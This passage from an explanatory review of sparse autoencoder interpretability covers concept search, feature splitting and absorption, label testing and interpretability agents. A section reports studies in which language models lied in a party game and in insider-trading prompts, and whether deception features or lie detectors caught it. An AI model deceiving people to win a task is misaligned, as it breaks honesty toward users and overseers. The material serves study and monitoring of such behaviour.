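Neighbour searches still need a starting point. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that the usual tools all share this limit, helping people who already know which feature or concept they want but giving little idea of what else a dictionary contains. Their Concept Explorer turns each feature's label into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then uses these to arrange the features on a map with several levels of detail. The top level shows only representative features, and selecting one opens the region it stands for. They tried it on 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, and found a rare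 feature for dashes and list markers by zooming into the punctuation region. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) is a related project that starts from a chosen set of concepts.

Concept Explorer's map depends on the quality of its labels, because it places features by the text of their labels rather than by their directions. GPT-5 mini wrote each label from the 16 passages on which the feature was strongest. One label covers file extensions, command-line keywords, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". That feature still has a position on the map, although it probably doesn't correspond to one concept. Marcílio-Jr and Eler demonstrated the tool with a worked example but did not test whether people find features faster with it.

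### What the searches found in 2024

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contain features for many well-known people, including Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These features are active on the person's name, descriptions of the person and relevant history. Features for countries, such as Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland, behave similarly. The dictionaries also contain features for landmarks, neighbourhoods and cities.

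Other features concern the form of a text. Some track elements of code so regularly that highlighting their activity resembles the syntax colouring in a code editor. Templeton and colleagues chose these features for Python, and found that they carried over in part to Java, which is related to Python, but not to the more distant Haskell. Others respond to a particular position in a list, whether the items are numbers, letters or names. In a test with several short lists, one per line, these features were inactive on the first line, probably because nothing yet indicated that the lines were lists.

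The searches also found features connected with harmful behaviour. Some respond to secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time, and treacherous turns, in which someone betrays others after gaining an advantage over them. Sycophancy has separate features for effusive praise, sarcastic praise and replying "me too". Other features respond to biological weapons, scam emails and hidden backdoors in code.

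To find features connected with the model's picture of itself, the researchers asked Claude questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?", and discarded features that were also active when they asked about the weather. Among those that remained were features for:

- ghosts, souls and angels
- robots and AI described as "he" or "she"
- an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity
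- being trapped or confined
- saying "I'm fine" without meaning it
- fictional characters who realise that they are fictional
- employees in service jobs
- quotation marks, and words of negation such as "never"

The last two entries are a reason to be cautious about the first few, because one question about the weather can't filter out everything unrelated to the self.

### Knowing about lies and lying

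Templeton and colleagues warn against reading such a list as a profile of Claude's character, distinguishing between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A wide range of training text includes many stories of betrayal and killer robots, and any model trained on it needs some way to represent them. The text that most strongly activates the treacherous-turn feature includes complaints about companies that introduce advertising once they dominate a market. The feature for biding one's time responds to descriptions of people waiting for revenge. Even features that are active during a conversation about the model itself can have innocent explanations, since a model might use features for emotions to say that it has none.

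It is more informative to check when a deception feature is active. *The Secret Agenda*, a small study by DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), tested this on examples of models lying. The researchers adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the villains. They showed 38 models a transcript in which the other players demand to know the model's allegiance, so that a lie could win the game. Every model lied at least once, though the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The researchers then checked features from Google DeepMind's open Gemma dictionaries. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

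So a deception feature can be active when there is no lie and inactive when there is one. The label may describe text about deception, such as a news report or a plot summary, which isn't what a player writes when telling a lie. The labels may also be wrong. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and checking a few labelled features doesn't rule out a better one elsewhere in the dictionary.

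Searches that start from behaviour do find differences. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared feature strengths when a model was instructed to answer truthfully and when it was instructed to deceive. A few features were almost entirely on under one instruction and off under the other, but they might respond to the instruction rather than the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues had a similar problem in a second experiment, with 149 prompts about insider trading. Together, the features separated cases where a Llama model made the illegal trade from cases where it refused. However, the most distinctive features had labels like "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Financial trading transactions", which suggest trading more than dishonesty.

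*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained some lie detectors on the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 27B, and others on all the sparse-autoencoder features for that layer. On most datasets, the detectors trained on features did about as well as those trained on activations, or slightly worse. The features as a group therefore retain the information about deception, even if no single feature with a promising label can serve as a lie detector.

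### Concepts too rare for a feature

Templeton and colleagues also tested how completely their dictionaries cover families of concepts. They gave the model a phrase ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that were most active on the last token. Claude wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept. For Feynman, a label about mid-20th-century physicists would be too general to count, but it would barely qualify if it added "especially Richard Feynman".

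Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the test found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The true figure might be somewhat higher, since the test misses any borough feature that ranks below the top five or has a poor label.

Whether a concept has its own feature depends in large part on how often it appears in the training data. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often their names occur in text like that used for training. Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature was always slightly below one divided by the number of live features.

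| Total features | Share dead | Live features | Frequency for an even chance: slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | once in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

So a concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens would probably have a feature in the largest dictionary but not in the two smaller ones. Dead features don't help cover rarer concepts. If every feature in the largest dictionary were alive, the same rule would put the threshold at about once in 34 million tokens.

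We would expect a rule of this kind if concepts follow Zipf's law, a common pattern in language in which the $n$th most frequent item has a frequency of about $c/n$ for some constant $c$. If a dictionary's $N$ live features represented the $N$ most frequent concepts, the cut-off would then be at a frequency of about $c/N$. Templeton and colleagues mention this link only as speculation. In real dictionaries, the chance that a concept has a feature rises gradually with its frequency around the threshold.

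The rule gives an idea of the resources needed to capture every concept. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. If the autoencoder must also see each concept some fixed number of times, the amount of training text has to grow in proportion to the dictionary. It isn't clear whether the limit comes from the autoencoder's training data or Claude's, because the two are very similar and a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the limit comes from the autoencoder's data, a less demanding solution is to train it on more text about the subject of interest. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that specialised sampling improves access to rare concepts.

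The reconstruction may still contain a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The 40% of boroughs without their own features might be represented in the same way, so there need not be an undiscovered feature for each one.

### One concept in several features

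Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones already had into more specific features, which is called feature splitting. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has one San Francisco feature, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. Not all the growth comes from splitting, since the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart near the San Francisco feature in the smallest.

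Whether splitting is a problem depends on which concepts the language model itself uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model's behaviour depends on punctuation in general, a search for a matching feature will fail because none remains.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word, a task with clear right answers. They used the model's open dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The prompt gives a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with a new word. In one dictionary, they found two features for words beginning with L, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter.

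Chanin and colleagues detect feature splitting with sparse probes. A probe's F1 score combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and is 1 only if both are perfect. They count a split when letting the probe use one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. A second feature clearly raised F1 for the letter L but hardly changed it for N. Splitting was more common in dictionaries with fewer active features per token. They don't consider it very harmful, because the parts are easy to identify and can be used together.

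### Features with holes

They were more worried about another problem, which they called feature absorption. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such words but not on "short". The model can spell "short", and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, recognises the S. Instead, a different feature that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants is active on this token.

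The "short" feature contained the missing information. Its direction overlaps with the probe's direction for S about a fifth as much as the main S feature's does, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so the two features contribute similar amounts of "starts with S" information. Setting the "short" feature to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After the researchers took the S direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest of it had no significant effect.

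Sparsity explains why training produces this arrangement. Let $d_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $d_2$ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. Since "short" always starts with S, the activations on this word are $d_1 + d_2$. With one feature for each direction, both are active at strength 1. But suppose the "short" feature takes on a share $\delta$ of the other direction, so that its decoder vector is $d_2 + \delta d_1$, and the S feature's encoder weights change to $d_1 - \delta d_2$. On "short", the S feature then has strength $1 - \delta$, and the reconstruction is

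$$(1-\delta)\,d_1 + (d_2 + \delta d_1) = d_1 + d_2,$$

which is still perfect. On other S-words nothing changes. The L1 penalty from the Claude 3 Sonnet objective, which multiplies each strength by the length of the decoder vector, becomes proportional to

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This falls steadily from 2 with no absorption to about 1.41 with complete absorption, when the S feature does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty also falls without the length factor, from 2 to 1. Training a TopK autoencoder similarly favours absorption, because it lets another feature be active within the fixed limit.

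They confirmed this with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, a small autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general concept stopped responding whenever both occurred, while the two unrelated features were unaffected. The autoencoder had one feature for each concept, so a shortage of features did not cause the failure.

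In real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where a linear probe detected a letter but none of the letter's main features did. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and affected the answer much more than any other feature. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones for small Qwen and Llama models, with both L1 and TopK training. Their count is probably too low, because it misses cases where several features together absorb the letter or where the main feature still fires, but weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

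Absorption was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries. So although a larger dictionary is more likely to have a feature for a rare concept, its general features are also more likely to stay inactive on some examples of their concept. This does not always happen, though. On "Bridge", the general feature for the word "bridge" was active alongside the specific one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

The term has since acquired a second meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for a general feature that replaces specific ones, for example a fruit feature that stands in for apple, banana and pear. Suppose $k$ fruits are active at once, each consisting of a shared fruit direction plus a separate part of length $\alpha$, and the penalty is $\lambda$ per active feature. Encoding each fruit separately costs $k\lambda$. Using only the fruit feature costs $\lambda$ plus an error of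 $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three active fruits and $\alpha^2 = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.45. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 1.5 with separate features and 1.4 with a shared feature. If only one fruit is active, the shared feature always has the higher loss. The formula predicted the switch to a shared feature in artificial data to within 15%. In dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the trained features were related to the prediction, but the formula only compares using separate features with using a shared one, and real dictionaries mix the two. A search can therefore fail because a specific feature has replaced the general one, or the reverse.

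### Attempts to close the holes

Matryoshka training, which makes the earliest features reconstruct the activations by themselves, reduces absorption but doesn't eliminate it. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used this method and also replaced a random 30% of the tokens in the training text with "…" before the language model processed them, to break up combinations that usually occur together. The table gives their scores for dictionaries of 4,096 features, where 100 would mean no absorption.

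| Active features per token | Pythia-160M: normal text | Pythia-160M: masked text | Gemma 2 2B: normal text | Gemma 2 2B: masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most in the sparsest dictionaries and made the Gemma dictionaries slightly worse at 80 and 160 active features. Allowing 40 active features instead of 20 helped more than masking did, but left more features to interpret. Heavier masking reduced absorption further on Pythia but worsened the reconstruction. Absorption grows with dictionary size, so these scores probably don't apply to dictionaries with millions of features.

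Other proposals change the autoencoder. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy of general and specific features into the dictionary. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages consistent use of features across examples. It reports less absorption than the designs it was compared with, including on a model with 8 billion parameters, with no loss in reconstruction quality. Both papers measure absorption using first letters, and a method that reduces it for spelling features may not do so for concepts such as deception. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts. It also reports partial absorption, where the main feature activates, but too weakly. The original measure does not count these cases.

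Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption might even help identify which concepts fall under others. In their artificial example, the specific feature's decoder vector contained the general concept's direction, but its encoder weights did not. Such a mismatch could reveal a hierarchy, although it can have other causes.

### When a feature is silent

If a monitor tracks a feature for insecure code and the feature stays at zero, the program may be secure. The vulnerability may also be of a type that a narrower feature has absorbed, or that another feature covers because the concept was split. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that, because of splitting and absorption, an inactive feature does not necessarily mean the information is absent. They add that a search can also fail because of the choice of layer or the autoencoder's design.

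Labelled examples help to tell these cases apart. If a linear probe can detect the concept in the original activations, the model represents that information, and any failure lies in the dictionary or the search. A probe on all the features together then shows whether the dictionary has preserved the information. If this probe also succeeds, sparse probes can show how many features share the information, and the examples that the main feature misses will show which other features activate instead.

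A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the concept might be present at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. For example, Claude's ability to list the London boroughs shows that the model stores their names somewhere, but not that each borough has its own direction halfway through the model.

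## Checking that a feature responds to what its label says

A search produces a candidate feature and a short label for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the label as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. If the label is "errors in computer code", the text should contain such an error whenever the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity. The feature should also be active whenever the text contains such an error, which they call sensitivity. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the usual names are precision for specificity and recall for sensitivity.)

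### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers usually start by reading the texts on which a feature is most active. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of neurons in the early language model BERT, showed that a convincing label based on one collection of texts can fail on others. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, it was most active on dated events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

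Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning of its own. Testing a label on several collections reveals when it describes a pattern found in only some of them.

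The strongest examples also cover only a small part of a feature's activity. Suppose a feature reaches strengths of 8 to 10 only on the Golden Gate Bridge, but activates a hundred times as often, at strengths of 1 to 3, on many other subjects. The top twenty examples would all show the bridge, and a label based on them would be wrong for about 99% of the feature's activations. Examples should therefore come from every level of activation. The tests in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) draw 50 passages that activate the feature from ten bands of activation strength and compare them with 50 random passages.

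### A rubric for specificity

Templeton and colleagues applied this idea to four features with straightforward labels, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. For each, they took about 1,000 activations from the autoencoder's training data and had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, compare the text with the label. It gave each activation one of four scores:

| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
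|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted token |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The researchers also checked some examples by hand. Strong activations matched the labels almost perfectly, but the scores fell as activations weakened. For example, a feature for transport infrastructure is strongly active on trains, ferries and tunnels, but also weakly active on repair instructions that describe which through-holes to use for particular parts.

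The rubric can't distinguish between several possible explanations for the results at low activation strengths. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The autoencoder may have separated the concepts imperfectly, or directions that aren't exactly perpendicular may interfere with each other. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that matters only at low strengths.

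Templeton and colleagues weren't very concerned about the weakest activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They had also found that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. The four features are not a representative sample. The test also uses only text on which a feature is active, so it can't find text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature.

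### How a language model writes and scores labels

With millions of features, researchers need a language model to write the labels as well as check them, an approach called automated interpretability. In a pipeline from the research group EleutherAI, the model receives passages that activate the feature, a record of how strongly it activates on each active token, and a list of the next tokens it makes more likely. The model then writes an explanation of the feature.

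A language model then uses the label to make predictions about passages that played no part in writing it. There are three common tests:

- In simulation, it predicts how strong the feature will be, for example on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers compare the predictions with the measured strengths.
- In detection, it sorts passages into those that match the label and those that don't.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

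*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates fuzzing with a label about the tight end position in American football. Marking "tight end" before a player's name is correct, but marking "about" and "men" in a sentence about football coaches is not. Fuzzing can therefore catch a label that fits the passage but not the tokens on which the feature is active.

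To illustrate the scoring with invented numbers, suppose that 60 of 1,000 passages contain an error in code, and that a feature is active on 40 of the 1,000.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage contains a code error | 36 hits | 24 misses |
| Passage contains no code error | 4 false alarms | 936 correctly inactive |

The specificity is 36/40, or 90%, and the sensitivity is 36/60, or 60%. If a detection test uses the 40 active passages and 40 random inactive ones, we would expect it to include only one miss, because one in 40 inactive passages contains an error. The sensitivity would then appear to be 36/37, or 97%, because the test leaves out nearly all the passages that the feature misses.

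Labels that are too broad also score well under the same sampling. "Computer code" would fit nearly all the active passages and, if code is rare in the collection, few of the random ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore choose inactive sentences that resemble the active ones, and report that this exposes biases in existing methods. In this example, the comparison passages would be working programs, which "computer code" would fit even though the feature is inactive on them.

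Even a carefully measured score needs a point of comparison. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in scores, so comparing scores across studies is risky. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines remain competitive with trained autoencoders on several common measures.

### Measuring what a feature misses

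Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is hard to produce, and because many features may represent something more specific than their labels suggest. If a feature is inactive on a text that matches its label, the feature may fail to detect some instances of the concept, or the label may be too broad.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activate a feature, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. So a good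 label usually, but not always, went with good sensitivity.

The new texts might have been bad examples, so human annotators compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its known examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features, but only 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size for Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to work better with larger dictionaries. These averages probably overrepresent simple, common concepts, because Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of features in the million-feature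 dictionaries.

A stricter test keeps the meaning of a text and changes only the wording. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, did this with TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. As they increased both the dictionary size and the number of features allowed per token, the sensitivity of rarer features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of the most common ones stayed above 0.95. When they varied the two settings separately, raising the number of features allowed per token from 32 to 128 reduced the sensitivity of rarer features from 0.645 to 0.497, but changing the dictionary size had little effect.

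The TopK rule explains much of this. Suppose a feature's reading is 2.02 and the lowest reading that TopK keeps is 2.00. A paraphrase that lowers the feature's reading by 0.05 can remove it from the selection, although the evidence for the concept has hardly changed. In GPT-2, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cut-off disappeared after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. With a larger $k$, the cut-off lies among many similar low readings, so small changes alter the selection more often. Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competitors on the paraphrase, which raised rare-feature sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points.

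Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with sensitivity slightly higher when more features were active. The two studies used different models, different kinds of rewriting and mostly different activation rules, and neither shows which of these differences matters. Definitions of "rare" also differ. Huang and colleagues used the term for features active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, a range that would exclude the Golden Gate Bridge feature because it is active far less often. Some features should also fail a paraphrase test, because a feature that responds to a particular word should switch off when that word is replaced.

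### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues tested one label by repeatedly looking for another explanation and choosing an example to rule it out. Feature 1,013,764 in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary (not the security vulnerability feature) became active on a short Python function that was meant to add "left" and "right" but misspelt "right" as "rihgt". From this example alone, the feature could have represented Python errors, spelling mistakes or several other things.

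| Test | Feature | Label ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelt name in C and Scheme | Active | Errors in Python only |
| "turn rihgt" in English directions | Inactive | Spelling mistakes in general, or the letters "rihgt" |
| Division by zero in Python | Active | Misspelt names in code |
| Asking a Python function to print a message −1 times | Active | Misspelt names and impossible arithmetic |

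The last test also counts against a label such as "code that crashes". Python would run that function without an error message and print nothing, though a programmer would still suspect a mistake.

In the training data, the feature was also active on array overflows, assertions that 1 equals 2, attempts to add text to a number, and programs that exit with an error code. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. They did not claim that it covers every kind, and suspected that the model has many features for different errors.

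By the standards that Lamsiyah and colleagues set out, this is much better evidence than a list of top examples. They consider a label moderately well supported if it predicts activity on new examples, and better supported if it survives difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The English misspelling is a difficult counterexample, although it is only one sentence. The tests do not compare the feature with others for code errors. They also leave open whether it represents the error itself or an expectation that an error message will follow, which is partly a question about output. (Templeton and colleagues also clamped the feature to see how the model's output changed.)

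### How labels fail

A label can be accurate and still fail to identify a feature, because many other features fit the same description. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features, but notes on some of them mention differences that the label leaves out, such as algebra, scientific writing or particular positions in the sentence.

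McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722$, or about 9.5 bits, and the labels supply 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits correspond to choosing among roughly seven features. We should expect some repetition, since features in different layers and models can all respond to plural nouns. But if someone writes that "the model uses the plural-noun feature", we can't tell which feature they mean.

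Detection can't reveal this problem, because a label that fits two features with the same pattern of activity gets the same score for both. McCann proposes pairing a passage that activates the feature with one that activates a similar feature instead. A model that sees only the label then has to rate the first passage as the better match. If the label fits both features equally well, the model will succeed about half the time. McCann has not yet tried this on a large set of automatically written labels.

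A feature can also respond to words that resemble its label but mean something else. In the benchmark *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats and found one with a strength of 33 on sentences about them. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. The feature was responding to the letters "cat", so the model rejected it. If it had tested only sentences about cats and unrelated sentences without those letters, the label would have seemed correct.

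People may also choose inputs to make a label fail. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) raises this concern because most evaluations use ordinary text rather than text written to mislead the autoencoder. The change needed in the activations can be small. If a feature's encoder weights have length one, moving the activations by a distance of 2 in the right direction is enough to reduce the feature's strength from 2 to 0. By a rough calculation, that is about 3% of the activations' typical length in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. An attacker can't move the activations directly and would have to find wording that has this effect.

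A label can correctly describe what activates a feature without predicting how the feature affects the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) studies activation and output effect separately, using only the weights. It compares a feature's encoder weights with the model's representations of input tokens to see which tokens activate the feature. It then compares the feature's decoder direction with the model's output weights to see which next tokens the feature promotes.

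In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers often matched a coherent group of input tokens but almost never a group of output tokens. In late layers, the pattern was reversed. An early feature might therefore respond to a word without making any related word more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of output tokens, although this share depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. These features affected the output as predicted. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and layer, removing one of them changed the score of its main token more than removing a comparable feature without such a group. This method can miss features that direct attention or influence later layers in some other way.

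### Labels revised by experiment

Most automatic labelling stops after one attempt. Newer systems use a label to write test passages, measure how strongly the feature activates on them and revise the label if it fails. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four possible explanations based on the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly. GPT-5 then writes tests for each explanation and accepts, rejects or refines it.

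Testing a label this way often narrows it. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes dictionaries with automatic labels, described one Qwen3 feature as responding to negative contractions with "n't". SAGE found that the feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't" but responded to the ending of "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, responded to locks that coordinate parallel programs but not to a lock on a door.

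The table compares the two sets of labels on ten randomly chosen features from each of three layers. Generative accuracy measures how reliably new text based on the label activates the feature. Predictive accuracy measures how well the label predicts the feature's activity on existing text.

| Model and layer | Generative accuracy: Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy: SAGE | Predictive accuracy: Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy: SAGE |
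|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Generative accuracy improved in all twelve combinations of model and layer that Han and colleagues tested, but predictive accuracy usually improved much less. One reason may be that narrow labels do better when they are used to write new text. If a feature responds to all plural nouns, text written from the label "the word 'dogs'" would reliably activate it, even though the label doesn't describe most of the feature's activity.

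*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write labels using similar feedback. The model proposes several labels for a feature, a second model writes texts to match each one, and training favours the labels whose texts produce the highest activation. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, generative accuracy rose to 46%, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written from it gave an activation of 0. The new label named the Dart programming language, and its text gave an activation of 136. But because training rewards the single strongest activation, it could favour labels that describe only the most extreme examples.

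Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, test each proposed label on 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 matched passages that shouldn't. After up to four rounds of revision, they rank all the labels on seven measures. A revised label came first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because a random ranking of four revised labels and one original would put a revised label first 80% of the time.

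Individual cases are more convincing. One feature was originally labelled as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology, but the tests showed that it mainly responded to informal French phrasing. For another feature, unrelated explanations continued to do about equally well, so the system reported the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing one.

Other work tries to disprove labels. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a language model looks for non-reasoning text that activates a supposed reasoning feature, which counts against the feature's specificity. It also looks for paraphrases of reasoning that don't activate the feature, which count against its sensitivity.

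Agents can run such experiments, but they don't always interpret the results correctly. Tan and colleagues asked ten agents to find features for 20 concepts in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,072 features. They scored how well each chosen feature separated texts about the concept from control texts, with 100 for perfect separation and 0 for chance. The best agent scored 92.9, compared with 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The gap was much larger on a test of whether strengthening the feature brought the concept into the model's output, where the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8.

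Several mistakes came from misreading measurements that the agents had already made. Claude Opus 5 wrote good test sentences to find a Portuguese feature, then chose a feature that was more active on the English control than on the Portuguese. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms after dismissing as negligible its activation of 70 on a medical history without symptoms. Running more tests didn't necessarily help. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score after writing an average of 39 test texts per concept, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and came seventh.

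These agents are hard to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may appear to reproduce a published analysis because it has memorised it, and that the published explanation may itself be subjective or incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that interpretability agents have not gained a clear advantage from current tools for accessing a model's internals, such as models trained to answer questions about activations.

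## Testing a feature across languages, images and levels of abstraction

A label can fit every English test sentence even if the feature responds only to the name "Golden Gate Bridge" and not to the bridge itself. To check, researchers have to replace the text with a translation or a photograph of the bridge, which should keep a feature for the bridge active. They also have to change the subject while keeping everything else as similar as possible, for example by substituting another red suspension bridge, which should weaken the feature or switch it off. The changes that should leave a feature active depend on its label. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should stay active when the vocabulary changes.

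### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

Templeton and colleagues ran a basic test of the Golden Gate Bridge feature across languages. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In all six languages, the feature had a higher average activation than any other.

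The bridge's name is written very differently in these sentences. The Greek version spells out the sounds of the English name, while the Russian one translates "golden gate" word for word, so the feature can't be detecting a particular spelling. But it might be responding to a set of names, one for each language, much as another feature in the same dictionary responds to the word "bridge" in several languages. The six sentences can't rule this out because they all name the bridge. A sentence that describes the bridge without naming it would be a better test.

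The check also lacks several controls. Wikipedia articles in different languages aren't always translations of one another, so a difference in activation between Korean and Greek could come from the facts each sentence mentions. Translations of a single sentence would remove this problem. Writing the same language in two alphabets would separate the effect of spelling from that of language. Greek sentences about other landmarks, such as Alcatraz or the Bay Bridge, would show whether the feature is as selective in Greek as in English, where it responds only weakly to other San Francisco sights. Later studies have used matched translations and alphabets, but they examined large groups of features rather than a single landmark feature.

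### The same sentence in two alphabets

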